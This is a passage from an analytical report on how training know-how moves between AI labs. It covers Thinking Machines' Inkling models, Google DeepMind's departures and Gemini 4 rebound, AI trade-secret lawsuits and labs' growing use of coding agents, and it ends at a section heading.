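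Inkling Small, a second model from the same lab, came out on 30 July. It uses only 12 billion parameters per token and also scored 40. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 31% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 40% for Inkling. The equal overall scores also suggest that pretraining compute was not the main limit, because the larger model should otherwise have scored higher. The lab may have closed the gap by improving its post-training in the two weeks between the releases, but it is more likely that both models were limited by something they shared, such as the data or the reinforcement learning tasks.

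A start-up can save up for one large training run and still be unable to afford the hundreds of smaller ones a lab uses to decide what goes into it. Thinking Machines hasn't said how many smaller runs it did. Its founders may have known from their time at OpenAI which experiments to skip, but they could not have brought results for a new model and new data.

The next model came less than four months later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, describes a model with 594 billion parameters that uses 17 billion per token, fewer than half as many as Inkling. It scored 31 on the new index, while Artificial Analysis gives the original Inkling 12 on what appears to be the same version. Thinking Machines attributes the improvement to more efficient pretraining and one large reinforcement learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks.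 For many of these tasks, a grader judged how the model approached the work as well as whether the code passed its tests.

Inkling 2 Small scored 31 points, one behind the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, 15 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and 27 behind Claude Opus 5.5. So veterans with less compute stayed behind the frontier but caught up with most of the other open-weight labs. The speed of the improvement suggests that much of Inkling's weakness came from being the lab's first model.

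In the company's own tests, Inkling 2 Small also beat Muse Spark Open, an open-weight Meta model, on all five of the coding and science tests for which the post gives both scores. The gap was narrowest on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, at 5.7% against 1.9%, and widest on FrontierCode, a test of realistic coding work, at 25.4% against 7.6%. Thinking Machines chose the tests, and Meta keeps its strongest models closed. Still, Meta's resources did not guarantee that it would produce the better open-weight model.

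### Four co-founders leave

Thinking Machines made this progress while losing many of its co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and by the end of August Zoph had moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta, according to Keenable. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, Axios notes, The Information reported that she was going back to OpenAI.

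Zoph had been chief technology officer, and losing him halfway through building a first model must have disrupted the work. The departures may have delayed Inkling or made it worse, but nobody outside the company can say by how much, or how much disagreements among the founders had already slowed the work.

What happened afterwards is easier to interpret. Three of the four founders had left at least six months before Inkling was released, and all four had left before Inkling 2 Small, which was much better. If the lab's know-how had been mostly tacit and held mostly by those four, its next model should have been worse. More likely, they had already turned much of what they knew into code and passed the rest to colleagues. But other veterans stayed, so this is stronger evidence that the lab could do without these four than that it could do without experienced people altogether.

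### How old the veterans' knowledge was

Murati and Zoph left OpenAI in September 2024, the month it released o1-preview. Zhao left for Meta in June 2025, after OpenAI had trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning than o1. Meta's recruits therefore brought more recent experience with the kind of training that mattered most in 2026. That could explain part of the difference between the two labs even if they had the same compute.

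Thinking Machines filled some of the gap from public sources, many of them Chinese. Inkling borrowed its expert layers from DeepSeek-V3 (weijinresearch, *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*) and used the Muon optimiser, which Moonshot had shown could train very large models. The lab began post-training with examples generated by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, then moved on to more than 30 million attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for a laptop and runs its middle layers three times for every token (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). ByteDance researchers had published a similar design, Ouro, a year earlier.

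Some of what the founders learned at OpenAI may be in parts of Inkling that the company hasn't described. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the model's training data documentation. But among the visible methods, people who had helped build OpenAI's models often chose published techniques. A veteran's knowledge of a lab's methods also starts to go out of date when they leave. By November 2026, most of Meta's recruits had been away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for more than a year, and they would have to rely on what they had found out since then to move past those labs.

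## Google DeepMind in 2026, when researchers left

While Meta and Thinking Machines were hiring experienced people, Google DeepMind was losing them. At least ten of its researchers went to Meta between January 2025 and August 2026, and three of the four leaders of its Gemini models left within seven weeks in the summer of 2026. If these people had important tacit knowledge, Google's next models should have suffered, unless most of what they knew was already in code, documents and their colleagues' heads.

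### From first place to tenth and back

| Date | What happened | Rank of Google's best model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | Briefly first |
| May 2026 | Google promises Gemini 3.5 Pro for June | |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer leaves for OpenAI, John Jumper for Anthropic | Often outside the top five |
| 22 July | Google says it has started pretraining Gemini 4 | |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat leave to found Discovery Loop; Demis Hassabis gives up day-to-day control | Eighth or ninth |
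| 2 September | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| 30 September | Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

The ranks from August onwards come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. These are ranks among models rather than companies, so one rival with several strong models can push Google down several places.

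Gemini led in November 2025, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon passed it, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by June, Google's models had also fallen behind those of the Chinese open-weight labs Z.ai and MiniMax. Both labs have far less money than Google, whose parent company planned to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (Reuters, 2026).

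In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a major new model for June. Most observers took this to mean Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Google never released it, as Mills (2026) notes in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models.

Shazeer and Jumper announced their exits within 48 hours of each other. Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders, and Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licensing deal that brought him back from a start-up. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. By 2026 he was a key member of Google's coding team, according to Outlook Business, which cites Bloomberg.

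Dean had been at Google for 27 years and was its chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power. Hassabis became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and the last of the four Gemini leaders, took over daily operations. Google said Hassabis's move was unconnected to the departures, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

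Two days later, SemiAnalysis declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that DeepMind's chances of reaching the frontier again had "dropped to zero".

### What Gemini 4 scored

Less than twelve weeks after that forecast, Google had the top-ranked model. Its recovery had begun with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 on September's version of the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model. Google improved most in its weakest area, long tasks in a computer terminal. On a test of these tasks, Argon succeeded 57% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

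Argon scored 50 on the harder index that Artificial Analysis launched in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a score of 59 for Carbon, the highest of any model. Carbon had the best score on four of the index's nine tests but did not lead in coding or office work. Google had given only selected users access to Carbon, as it had with Argon.

Gemini 4 Neon, which anyone could use, scored 61 in November, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On a separate index of coding agents, it scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google had therefore caught up in coding, the skill it was most criticised for neglecting.

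Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some employees found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests, though Google called the report inaccurate. On the September index, Argon generated about 62,000 tokens per task, while GPT-6 Astra generated 27,000 for the same score. Google's models may still reason less efficiently than OpenAI's, even where their scores are equal. But most of the October index uses private test material, so training for public benchmarks is unlikely to explain all of Google's rise.

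### Zeki's count of arrivals and departures

Reporters mostly follow famous people, but Zeki Data, a British data company, tried to count everyone. It tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in these roles |
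|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | Not given |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

The growth rates are averages over several years. So DeepMind was still gaining staff in these roles, but it gained far fewer people for each one it lost than in 2023.

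This ratio can fall without anyone extra leaving, because

arrivals / departures = 1 + g/d

where g is the growth in staff over the period and d is the share of staff who left, both measured against the number at the start. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers leave every year. If the lab grows by 110% in a year, its ratio is 12. If it grows by 10%, its ratio is 2, although people are leaving at the same rate. Young companies that are doubling in size will therefore look better on this measure than an old one, even if their staff are no more loyal.

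Slower growth may account for part of DeepMind's fall. According to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), Google said in July that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Those figures come from the company and leave out the August exits. Zeki's latest ratio, by contrast, covers only about the first half of the third quarter, because the firm compiled its data before the quarter ended.

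Zeki also found what it calls a net loss of language-model and multimodal expertise. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. But many more people joined than left. At two arrivals per departure, about 31 of these specialists would have joined for every 19 who left. The number of specialists at DeepMind would have fallen only if fewer than about 1.2 people had joined for each person who left. Zeki's percentages don't show whether the newcomers were less experienced.

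Because Zeki relied on public information, it may also have missed people with no public profile, and people who join secretive start-ups may take months to update theirs. The firm left out managers and executives, so it may have excluded some of the departures that attracted the most attention. Its figures are therefore a better measure of the ordinary movement of engineers than of the loss of Gemini's leaders.

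### Whether the exits came before the trouble

Google's trouble with coding began about a year before Shazeer and Jumper left. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that many of the mistakes dated from the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were training models to carry out long programming tasks with tools. An employee who had worked on model training gave Axios a similar account.

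Both sources are anonymous and could be the same person, but other evidence supports them. On 21 April 2026, two months before Shazeer and Jumper left, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described Google's leaders as anxious about falling behind. Capital Brief reported that Google had by then formed a special team, led by the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, to improve its coding models. In July, Pichai admitted to investors that Google needed to improve at coding.

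The failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro also had causes that preceded the June exits. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google was short of compute, and Flash models take less of it to modify than the larger Pro models, so several teams could try different ideas on Flash at once. According to Outlook Business, Google updated the training data in late June to improve performance but was disappointed with the results.

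Shazeer left less than two weeks before the model was due at the end of June. That was too late to have caused the original delay, but losing him could have made it harder to rescue the model in July.

Some researchers also seem to have left because Google was behind. Three current and two former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including frustration over Google's position, falling morale, large cash offers from rivals, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up.

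Some people left for reasons unrelated to the rankings. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's stricter publication rules made it less attractive to people who wanted academic careers. Kahn notes that neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained their decision, and doubts that money was the main reason for either.

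The departures could still have put Google further behind, even if it was already behind when they happened. Kan and colleagues say that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning people had left recently. They say they warned clients about these losses some months before August. Some people had left much earlier. Kan and colleagues mention one known as Tibo, who joined OpenAI in July 2024 after nine years at Google and DeepMind. Tibo co-led OpenAI's first coding agent team and now runs Codex, its coding product. If a few people like Tibo had stayed, they might have persuaded Google to take coding seriously sooner.

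But Google probably lost many of its researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025, when Meta did most of its hiring, and Google still had the leading model that November. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the later fall on priorities and did not say that Google had forgotten how to train a model.

Comparing companies can't settle the question either. Anthropic had by far the highest ratio of arrivals to departures in 2025 and some of the best models in 2026. Keeping good people may have helped it produce good models, but researchers also like to join a company that is already ahead.

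### How much Google depended on its leaders

Gemini 4 is a better test of the June departures than of the August ones. On 22 July, Pichai told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. Dean, Vinyals, Le and Ghemawat left two weeks later, and Argon came out eight weeks after that. The four had probably approved or designed much of the model before they left. Even Shazeer may have influenced it, since planning for a run of that size would have begun well before July.

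Google's remaining staff still had to turn a pretrained model into one that could carry out long tasks, which Google had been bad at, and they did this while the organisation was changing around them. They then produced Carbon only four weeks after Argon, and it scored nine points higher on the same index. Both models have the same standard price per token, which suggests that they may be similar in size and that much of the gain came from post-training. If so, Google still had people who were good at reinforcement learning, despite the losses that Kan and colleagues describe.

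Three of Gemini's four leaders left and Google's position improved, which counts against the idea that only a few famous people know how to build a frontier model. Most of what those three knew about the current methods was probably written down, built into software or familiar to colleagues. Thinking Machines similarly lost four co-founders and then released a much better model.

A lab's leaders also decide what to work on next, and a bad choice can take a year to show. Google's neglect of coding in mid-2025 did little visible harm until 2026. If losing Dean and Vinyals has damaged Google's judgement about research, the first sign may come in the generation after Gemini 4, because they will have influenced that generation's design much less.

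Compute also complicates the test. Reuters reports that Pichai described Gemini 4 as a significantly larger model, and The Decoder reports that he said the next generation of frontier AI needed "much larger base models". A larger training run could have made up for lost expertise, just as a rich lab in 2022 could have copied GPT-3 inefficiently by spending more. So Gemini 4 shows that a company with Google's chips can lose several leaders and return to the top, but a lab with a tenth of the chips might not have managed it.

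But Google already had plenty of chips in June, when Z.ai and MiniMax were ahead of it. Part of its problem was how it used them. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* says that Google teams were competing for computing resources. Google was also selling a large share of its supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of Google's shipments of its own AI chips between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the chips Anthropic rents.

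Kan and colleagues argued that Google's real weakness was a slow and timid culture, which new people would not fix. Several of Kahn's sources made a similar complaint about bureaucracy. In this report's terms, that would be a lack of team knowledge, because skilled individuals were working in an organisation that used them badly. The recovery suggests that such a weakness can be overcome within months. Kavukcuoglu, who had been directly involved in the coding effort since spring, now had more authority, which may even have helped. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement came from that change and how much from work already under way.

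Google was also hiring throughout this period. Its recruits included Barret Zoph, a Thinking Machines co-founder who had led post-training research at OpenAI. Judging by Zeki's figures, about two researchers or engineers joined for each one who left. Some of them may have brought the knowledge of coding agents that Google lacked, although the published data doesn't show where they came from. A lab can replace lost know-how this way only if experienced people want to join it.

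### Where DeepMind's leavers went

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%). The true share may be somewhat lower if people who join small start-ups are slower to say so publicly.

These companies have both the money to hire researchers and the compute to make use of them. Someone who knows how to keep a training run stable on tens of thousands of chips is worth much less to an employer with a few thousand, and would have less interesting work there. Many of the jobs are in the same few cities, so researchers can often change employers without moving, though non-compete terms can delay their start.

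With each move, the new employer can learn what another frontier lab tried, including failed experiments that were never published. Zoph worked at OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI again and then DeepMind in about two years. Someone with that history can tell colleagues which approaches are worth trying again, even without copying a file or revealing a secret. Enough moves like this would tend to keep the frontier labs close in capability.

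Open-weight developers mostly miss out on departing researchers. The best of these developers are Chinese, pay their junior staff much less than American labs do, and operate in a country that has begun to restrict travel by its AI specialists. They can study a frontier lab's models, but few of their staff can explain what went wrong inside the lab. This could account for some of the lag, but its effect is hard to separate from that of compute, because the labs with the most chips also attract the most experienced people.

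Part of what Meta learned from DeepMind's staff may, however, reach outsiders through Meta's open-weight models. DeepMind has also lost hiring share to Mistral, a French company that releases many open-weight models. DeepMind made 49% of the hires in these roles across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries. These figures cover all recruits, so they don't show how many people moved from DeepMind to Mistral.

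Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which set out to build open-weight models. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. ByteDance, where a former Google researcher runs the main AI team, is winning a growing share of research hires in Asia.

Some developers outside the frontier labs have therefore gained experience from DeepMind, but it hasn't put them ahead of the others. In December 2026 the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, and the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. Google belongs to the group of labs that exchange staff, yet in June it was behind two Chinese labs that had hired few people from any lab in that group.

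## Lawsuits and contracts that restrict what leavers take

Someone who leaves Google DeepMind for a rival can take years of experience with large training runs, but may not take a copy of Google's code. Recent lawsuits show how courts apply this distinction and what AI companies will sue to protect.

### What a leaver may use

In US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, data mixtures and learning-rate schedules can all qualify. An owner who sues must also show misappropriation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) lists three kinds: acquiring a secret while having reason to know that someone got it improperly, disclosing it without the owner's consent, and using it without consent. Independent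 discovery is legal, so DeepSeek breaks no trade-secret law if it finds a setting through its own experiments that OpenAI keeps secret.

Trade secret law can protect a secret fact even if the leaver carries it only in memory, but it doesn't cover general skill, such as a feel for when a loss curve looks wrong. To keep that skill away from competitors, an employer needs a non-compete clause, which stops people from joining a rival for some time after they leave.

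California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most of these clauses. Its courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", a theory that lets courts in some other states act against a leaver whose new job would make it almost impossible to avoid using the old employer's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, traces this rejection to a 2002 ruling that the theory would in effect turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes.

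English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Employers can also use garden leave, paying people to stay at home during their notice period. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it can keep some leavers idle for months, which OpenAI cannot do in San Francisco. Its contracts are private, so it isn't clear how many people have such terms or how long the restrictions last.

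Such a delay holds back tacit knowledge as well as secrets, and both lose value in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a training recipe that was the best available when a researcher left would, six months later, need about 1.7 times as much compute as the new best one.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

| Case | What the accuser says people took | In what form | Position in late 2026 |
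|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Source code and other secrets of the Grok models | Computer files | No final ruling reported |
| xAI v. OpenAI | The same, plus data centre methods and business plans | Files, and a talk at a job interview | Dismissed for good |
| United States v. Ding | Google's AI technology | More than 2,000 pages of documents | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage, appealing |
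| Apple v. OpenAI | Designs for consumer devices | Prototypes, and information from job candidates | Not yet tried |

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024, as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped train its Grok models. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accuses Li of copying confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, then deleting logs to hide it. xAI says Li had just sold about $7 million of its shares and resigned three days after the copying, with a job waiting at OpenAI. It also says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document with a lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

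xAI claims the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". A plaintiff has every reason to exaggerate. Some Chinese companies needed only six months from a standing start to roughly match the best open-weight models, presumably without anyone's stolen code.

In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), although its title still includes the word "proposed". The order barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff. Both bans would end once xAI confirmed that its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted. Li would then still have to keep xAI's secrets, but could join a competitor with everything learned from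 training Grok.

To get this emergency order, xAI had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, but it did not yet have to prove its case. The case then slowed because the FBI was also investigating. According to Beck Reed Riden, agents had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and Li invoked the right against self-incrimination when xAI asked where its data was. The suit was still open in June 2026.

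### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, after eight people had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again, with no further chance to amend it, on 15 June. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything.

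xAI had failed to connect OpenAI to the alleged thefts. In the tentative reasoning that Lin issued before the first dismissal, the judge went through the leavers one by one. Li had never worked at OpenAI, which had withdrawn its offer. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code about a month before starting there, but xAI gave no facts to suggest that Fraiture used it in the new job. Holding OpenAI responsible anyway would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI's earlier success had hurt it here: by keeping Li out of OpenAI, it lost any chance to argue that Li had used the files there.

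After the first dismissal, xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's last version of the complaint, filed in March, came closer to the question of memory, because it centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports xAI's theory that OpenAI wanted to hear about reinforcement learning and post-training because it was "lagging" in both. OpenAI says it never acquired any xAI secrets, and its o1-preview had come out ten months before Grok 4, so the theory is doubtful. But it does show which know-how xAI thought a competitor would want.

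Lin ruled that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. A lab can therefore learn a lot from interviews at little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets and has no reason to think it is hearing them. The candidate runs a greater risk, since the former employer can sue them directly.

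### Proving that a stolen method went into a model

Even if the case had continued, the company would have had to prove that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes how other technology companies have done this from the outside. In a 2015 case, for example, the software company Autodesk pointed to a competitor's program that had the same odd bugs as its own.

In 2019, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a company that its former chief executive had founded. The new company had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, where WeRide's code would have needed it.

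Language models rarely provide clues like these, because their weights reveal little about the training method. Unusually fast progress is also weak evidence of theft, since several labs have made large gains in a few months, and a plaintiff would have to rule out public papers, more compute and independent discovery as explanations. A stolen training method is therefore hard to trace unless the thief also left evidence of copying files.

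### Linwei Ding's files

Prosecutors had such a trail in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said Ding had told investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer.

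In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, meant to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew that this would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence on that last point and upheld the others. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October, the US government sanctioned Ding's start-up and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Ding was appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over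 US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's start-up is not among the developers of China's leading models. This is only weak evidence that files are of little use without experienced people, because US agents arrested Ding in March 2024, about three months after Ding resigned from Google. Ding's pitch to investors was also about building computers, which is a different job from training models.

### Apple's case against OpenAI

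On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and its hardware start-up, io Products, along with two former Apple employees. One of them, Tang Yew Tan, is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple claims that OpenAI urged Apple staff to disclose sensitive information while recruiting them (So, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*). It also alleges that people brought prototypes to "show and tell" interviews (Constantin, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs*).

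More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Hiring them was legal in itself, so Apple will have to show that OpenAI improperly obtained or used particular secrets. In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. No court has found that these allegations are true.

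If Apple can support its account of the interviews, it will have evidence that the new employer asked for the secrets, which xAI's case lacked. An earlier California ruling suggests that such evidence can persuade a court. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred an AI data company from using information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring a competitor's employee. However, Apple's case concerns consumer devices, so even a clear win would provide little evidence about know-how for training models.

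### What xAI says it needs to protect

Lawsuits also show what companies claim is valuable. In its complaint against Li, xAI lists model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts and "know-how" among its trade secrets. A plaintiff loses nothing by making such a list broad, so it doesn't show which items matter most.

xAI was more specific when it challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In a filing that MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes, the company said it must keep secret how much data it uses, where the data comes from and how it makes up its datasets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California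 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether a full data recipe is a trade secret, since the law requires only high-level summaries.

### Why the cases are mostly about files

Court remedies protect withheld knowledge much better than tacit knowledge. A judge can order an engineer to hand over a laptop, and an expert can check that the files are gone. But a court can't remove the engineer's sense of which experiments are worth running, and California won't bar the engineer from working for a competitor. So trade-secret law probably slows the copying of code and data far more than the spread of skill.

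The law may also help explain why the former OpenAI staff at Thinking Machines often chose published techniques. They may have thought these were the best available, but using a published method also carries no risk of a trade-secret suit from a former employer.

The main objection to drawing conclusions from these cases is that companies sue over what they can prove. Copying files leaves logs, so it is easier to prove than a remark to a new colleague, which usually leaves no record. Memory could therefore be the more important route for secrets, even though most of the court records concern files. Labs may also tolerate some losses because they hire from competitors themselves. Some companies may sue for other reasons, and OpenAI calls xAI's case part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk.

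Cases about spoken secrets occasionally reach the courts. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's AI technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, and the case reached prosecutors only because the alleged method left a physical device behind.

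American law affects Chinese open-weight labs mainly by making it riskier for people in the United States to bring them files. Once a company in China has a file, a US court can do little to stop the company from using it. China's limits on travel by its own AI specialists can keep skills as well as documents in the country.

### Gilson's case for letting staff leave

Preventing leavers from joining competitors might not help their industry. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued this in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), which compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Both were thriving in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley later pulled far ahead. Gilson pointed out that Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, whereas others had credited Silicon Valley's more open business culture.

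In Gilson's account, Californian engineers moved freely between companies and took with them tacit knowledge that trade-secret law could not protect. Each company would have liked to keep its own people while hiring everyone else's, but none could enforce a non-compete, so they all lost know-how to their neighbours and gained more from them.

Later work by economists supports the first step of the argument. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that computer workers changed employers more often in California, including outside Silicon Valley, than in other states' technology clusters. They found no such difference in other industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation. It is harder to show that this movement made Silicon Valley richer, because Silicon Valley and Route 128 also differed in other ways. For example, Route 128 depended on minicomputers,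 which personal computers displaced.

If Gilson is right, California's rules could lengthen the open-weight lag even though they make it harder for each frontier lab to keep its know-how. Frontier labs lose people mainly to one another, so the group as a whole may advance faster than labs outside it. Chinese labs have a similar cluster in Beijing, even though Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years. But little of the know-how that moves between companies in San Francisco reaches Beijing.

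## AI agents that do engineering inside the labs

Labs fight over departing employees because so much know-how is in people's heads. During 2026, though, frontier labs handed a growing share of their engineers' work to AI agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages of this change at the company. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–26 agents were writing and editing whole files.

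An agent can't leave for a competitor, and a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If know-how is moving into agents and the records of their work, frontier labs may come to depend less on the staff they are trying to keep. But these labs also sell agents, so a team that has never trained a large model can buy some of the same help.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, how they spend their own time, and what the research produces in code, experiments and model scores. For delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the share agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours,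 the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed during those months. That alone could account for much of the rise, because success varies so much by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that serves a finished model to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks rose from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would go from 30% to 47% without the agents improving. The changing mix could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers began delegating harder work as they came to trust them.

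The amount of use is easier to measure. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, though this doesn't show whether their work was any good. OpenAI also asked 101 people, hypothetically, how much of their team's headcount three months of access to frontier agents would be worth. The median answer was 40%.

### Which parts of a training engineer's job agents can do

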